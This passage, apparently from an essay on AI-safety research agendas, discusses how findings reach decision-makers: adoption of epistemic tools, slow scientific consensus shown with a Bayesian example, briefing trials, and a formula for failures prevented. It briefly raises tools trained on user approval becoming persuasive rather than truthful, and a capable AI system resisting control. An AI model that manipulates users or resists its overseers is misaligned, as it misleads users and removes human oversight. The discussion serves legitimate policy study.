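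People who plan these tools expect adoption to become one of the main obstacles. A few years ago the underlying models were too weak. They are now good enough for many uses, but few people have put serious effort into building the tools. Once AI can do most of that building, computing power, ways to test the tools, and users who trust them may be in short supply. Because earlier projects of this kind mostly achieved little, the new designers prefer to feed information into services that people already use, such as Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts on the social network X. The American cities' experience supports this plan, since they were much more willing to change letters they already sent than to add new ones.

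People can also trust tools too easily. They use tools they trust and tend to trust tools that many others use, so a mediocre tool that arrives early could keep its lead after better ones appear. This would resemble an information cascade. The designers' main remedy is to make tools open, so that outsiders can inspect how a tool reached its answer. Organisations that can't afford to build tools could also publish tests of other people's.

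Forecasts are the easiest to test, because they can eventually be checked against events. There is no comparable check on whether an explanation has clarified a concept or merely satisfied the reader. A company that trains a tool on its users' approval may therefore end up with one that is better at persuading than at finding the truth, and its users might not notice.

Proponents of these proposals treat trust and adoption as central problems, which counts against the charge that nobody thinks about uptake. But they focus on the adoption of tools rather than of findings about AI risk. An excellent tool might help an official form more accurate beliefs about a danger, but there might still be nobody whose job is to respond to it.

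### Whether scientists will agree in time

Findings about AI risk may also go unused because scientists take too long to agree on them. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours even when they are true. Science also admits only certain kinds of evidence, so people who start with very different beliefs can end up agreeing, but this takes longer. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus and 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

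A small example shows where the delay comes from. Suppose Ann has a credence of 10 percent in some claim about AI risk, and Bob has a credence of 1 percent. Studies then appear one at a time, and each result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds start at 1 to 9 and double with each study. After four studies they are 16 to 9, so she thinks the claim is probably true. Bob's odds start at 1 to 99, and he will accept the claim only at a credence of 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. The number of studies he needs, n, must satisfy

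2ⁿ / 99 ≥ 19

which takes 11 studies. If one study appears each year, Bob agrees seven years after Ann changed her mind, although both of them reasoned correctly throughout.

The post warns that such delays could be deadly with AI, because the systems change faster than scientists can study them. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to test newer tools, the experiment broke down because programmers, afraid of doing their normal tasks without AI, dropped out or changed what they worked on.

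The post still argues against relaxing governments' standards of evidence, because this would probably lead to vaccine bans sooner than to careful AI rules. It also argues that there is reason for hope, because rapid progress in AI produces evidence rapidly too. If one of Bob's studies appeared every month, he would agree within a year. But the studies have to bear on the same claim, and a study of this year's model may reveal little about next year's.

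The comparison with climate change has limits. People retell the climate story, like the ulcer story, partly because Arrhenius was right. Agreement was also not the last step, since emissions kept rising after the IPCC's first report.

Scientists may also need an institution that helps them agree. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found several ways of producing evidence for AI policy and a few new ways of summarising it, but "a complete void on consensus formation". He proposes that the NeurIPS conference take on this role, starting with pilots that borrow from the IPCC. The Singapore meetings meet only part of the need. Their participants agreed on what to study, which is easier than agreeing on how large the risks are, but they did not all agree on which topics should come first.

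Better arguments might shorten the delay. Alex Flint's 2021 essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* argues for precaution from a few premises, including that highly capable AI is likely this century and that uncoordinated companies pursuing profit increase the danger. Navaie argues that the essay leaves open how researchers should justify and audit their claims about safety, and offers his code of norms to fill that gap. Sceptics have more reason to believe claims that others have audited. The code would help make findings worth believing, but people could believe them without acting on them.

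Governments may have to decide before scientists agree. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*. Early measures against a risk may turn out to be useless, but waiting for clear evidence can leave the risk unaddressed. The consensus recommends structured methods for judging dangers that have not yet occurred, which nuclear engineers use and AI companies mostly do not. With such methods, a government could take cheap precautions when its credence in a risk is low and save expensive ones for when it is higher.

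### Reasons to leave the agendas as they are

Even if the agendas say little about uptake, that might be sensible. Other disciplines have spent decades studying how knowledge spreads, and hundreds of trials have tested ways to change doctors' practice alone. AI safety researchers may only need to read the results. That depends on whether the results apply to AI companies, which face intense competition and would find some safety measures very expensive.

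Researchers could check this by testing whether AI companies follow the pattern from the American cities. They would list the safety practices proposed to AI companies since 2023, sort them into changes to existing procedures and entirely new ones, and count how many of each the companies use. If companies adopt changes to existing procedures far more often, as the cities did, the older research is probably a good guide. If companies mainly copy their rivals, or adopt only what costs nothing, the field needs its own studies.

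Another defence is that the field already works on uptake in practice, by training newcomers, placing people in government and writing for officials. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence for policymakers with the help of more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that AI moves too fast for a yearly report, so they began to publish updates in between. The United Nations has its own panel of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has already published its *Preliminary Report*.

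The number of experts and countries involved in a report doesn't show whether any official made a different decision because of it. A trial like the one with Brazilian mayors could test this. The next report's writers could offer briefings to several hundred government agencies, brief a randomly chosen half immediately and the rest six months later, and compare the two groups' decisions in the meantime. If the briefed agencies acted differently, that would justify the practical work; otherwise, the field would have good reason to study what else might influence them.

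There are too few leading AI companies for a trial of this kind. Suppose 16 took part, and six of the eight that received a briefing adopted a safety practice, compared with two of the eight that did not. Even if briefings had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. To study companies, researchers would have to rely more on interviews and internal records.

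Urgency may be the best argument for putting technical work first. The safety researcher Paul Christiano long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If he is right, a five-year study of how officials weigh evidence could finish too late to help.

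But a technical method also does nothing until someone uses it. As a rough formula:

share of failures prevented = share for which a working method exists × share of those methods in use

Suppose working methods exist for preventing 80 percent of dangerous failures, but companies use only 30 percent of those methods. They then prevent 24 percent of failures. Developing methods for another 10 percent of failures would raise this to 27 percent, while getting companies to use another 10 percent of the methods would raise it to 32 percent. Now suppose methods exist for only 20 percent of failures and companies use 90 percent of them, which prevents 18 percent of failures. Developing methods for another 10 percent of failures would then raise the total to 27 percent, while getting companies to use every existing method would raise it only to 20 percent.

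Independent investigations of serious incidents could show which case is closer to the truth. Investigators would ask whether a method existed that could have prevented each incident, whether the people responsible knew about the method, and why they did not use it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* says that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods and blames weak market incentives for some of them, but it gives no count. A count would be a better guide to familiar harms than to the one Christiano fears. Companies may know how to stop a chatbot from encouraging a user's delusions but have no reliable way to control a much more capable system that resists them.
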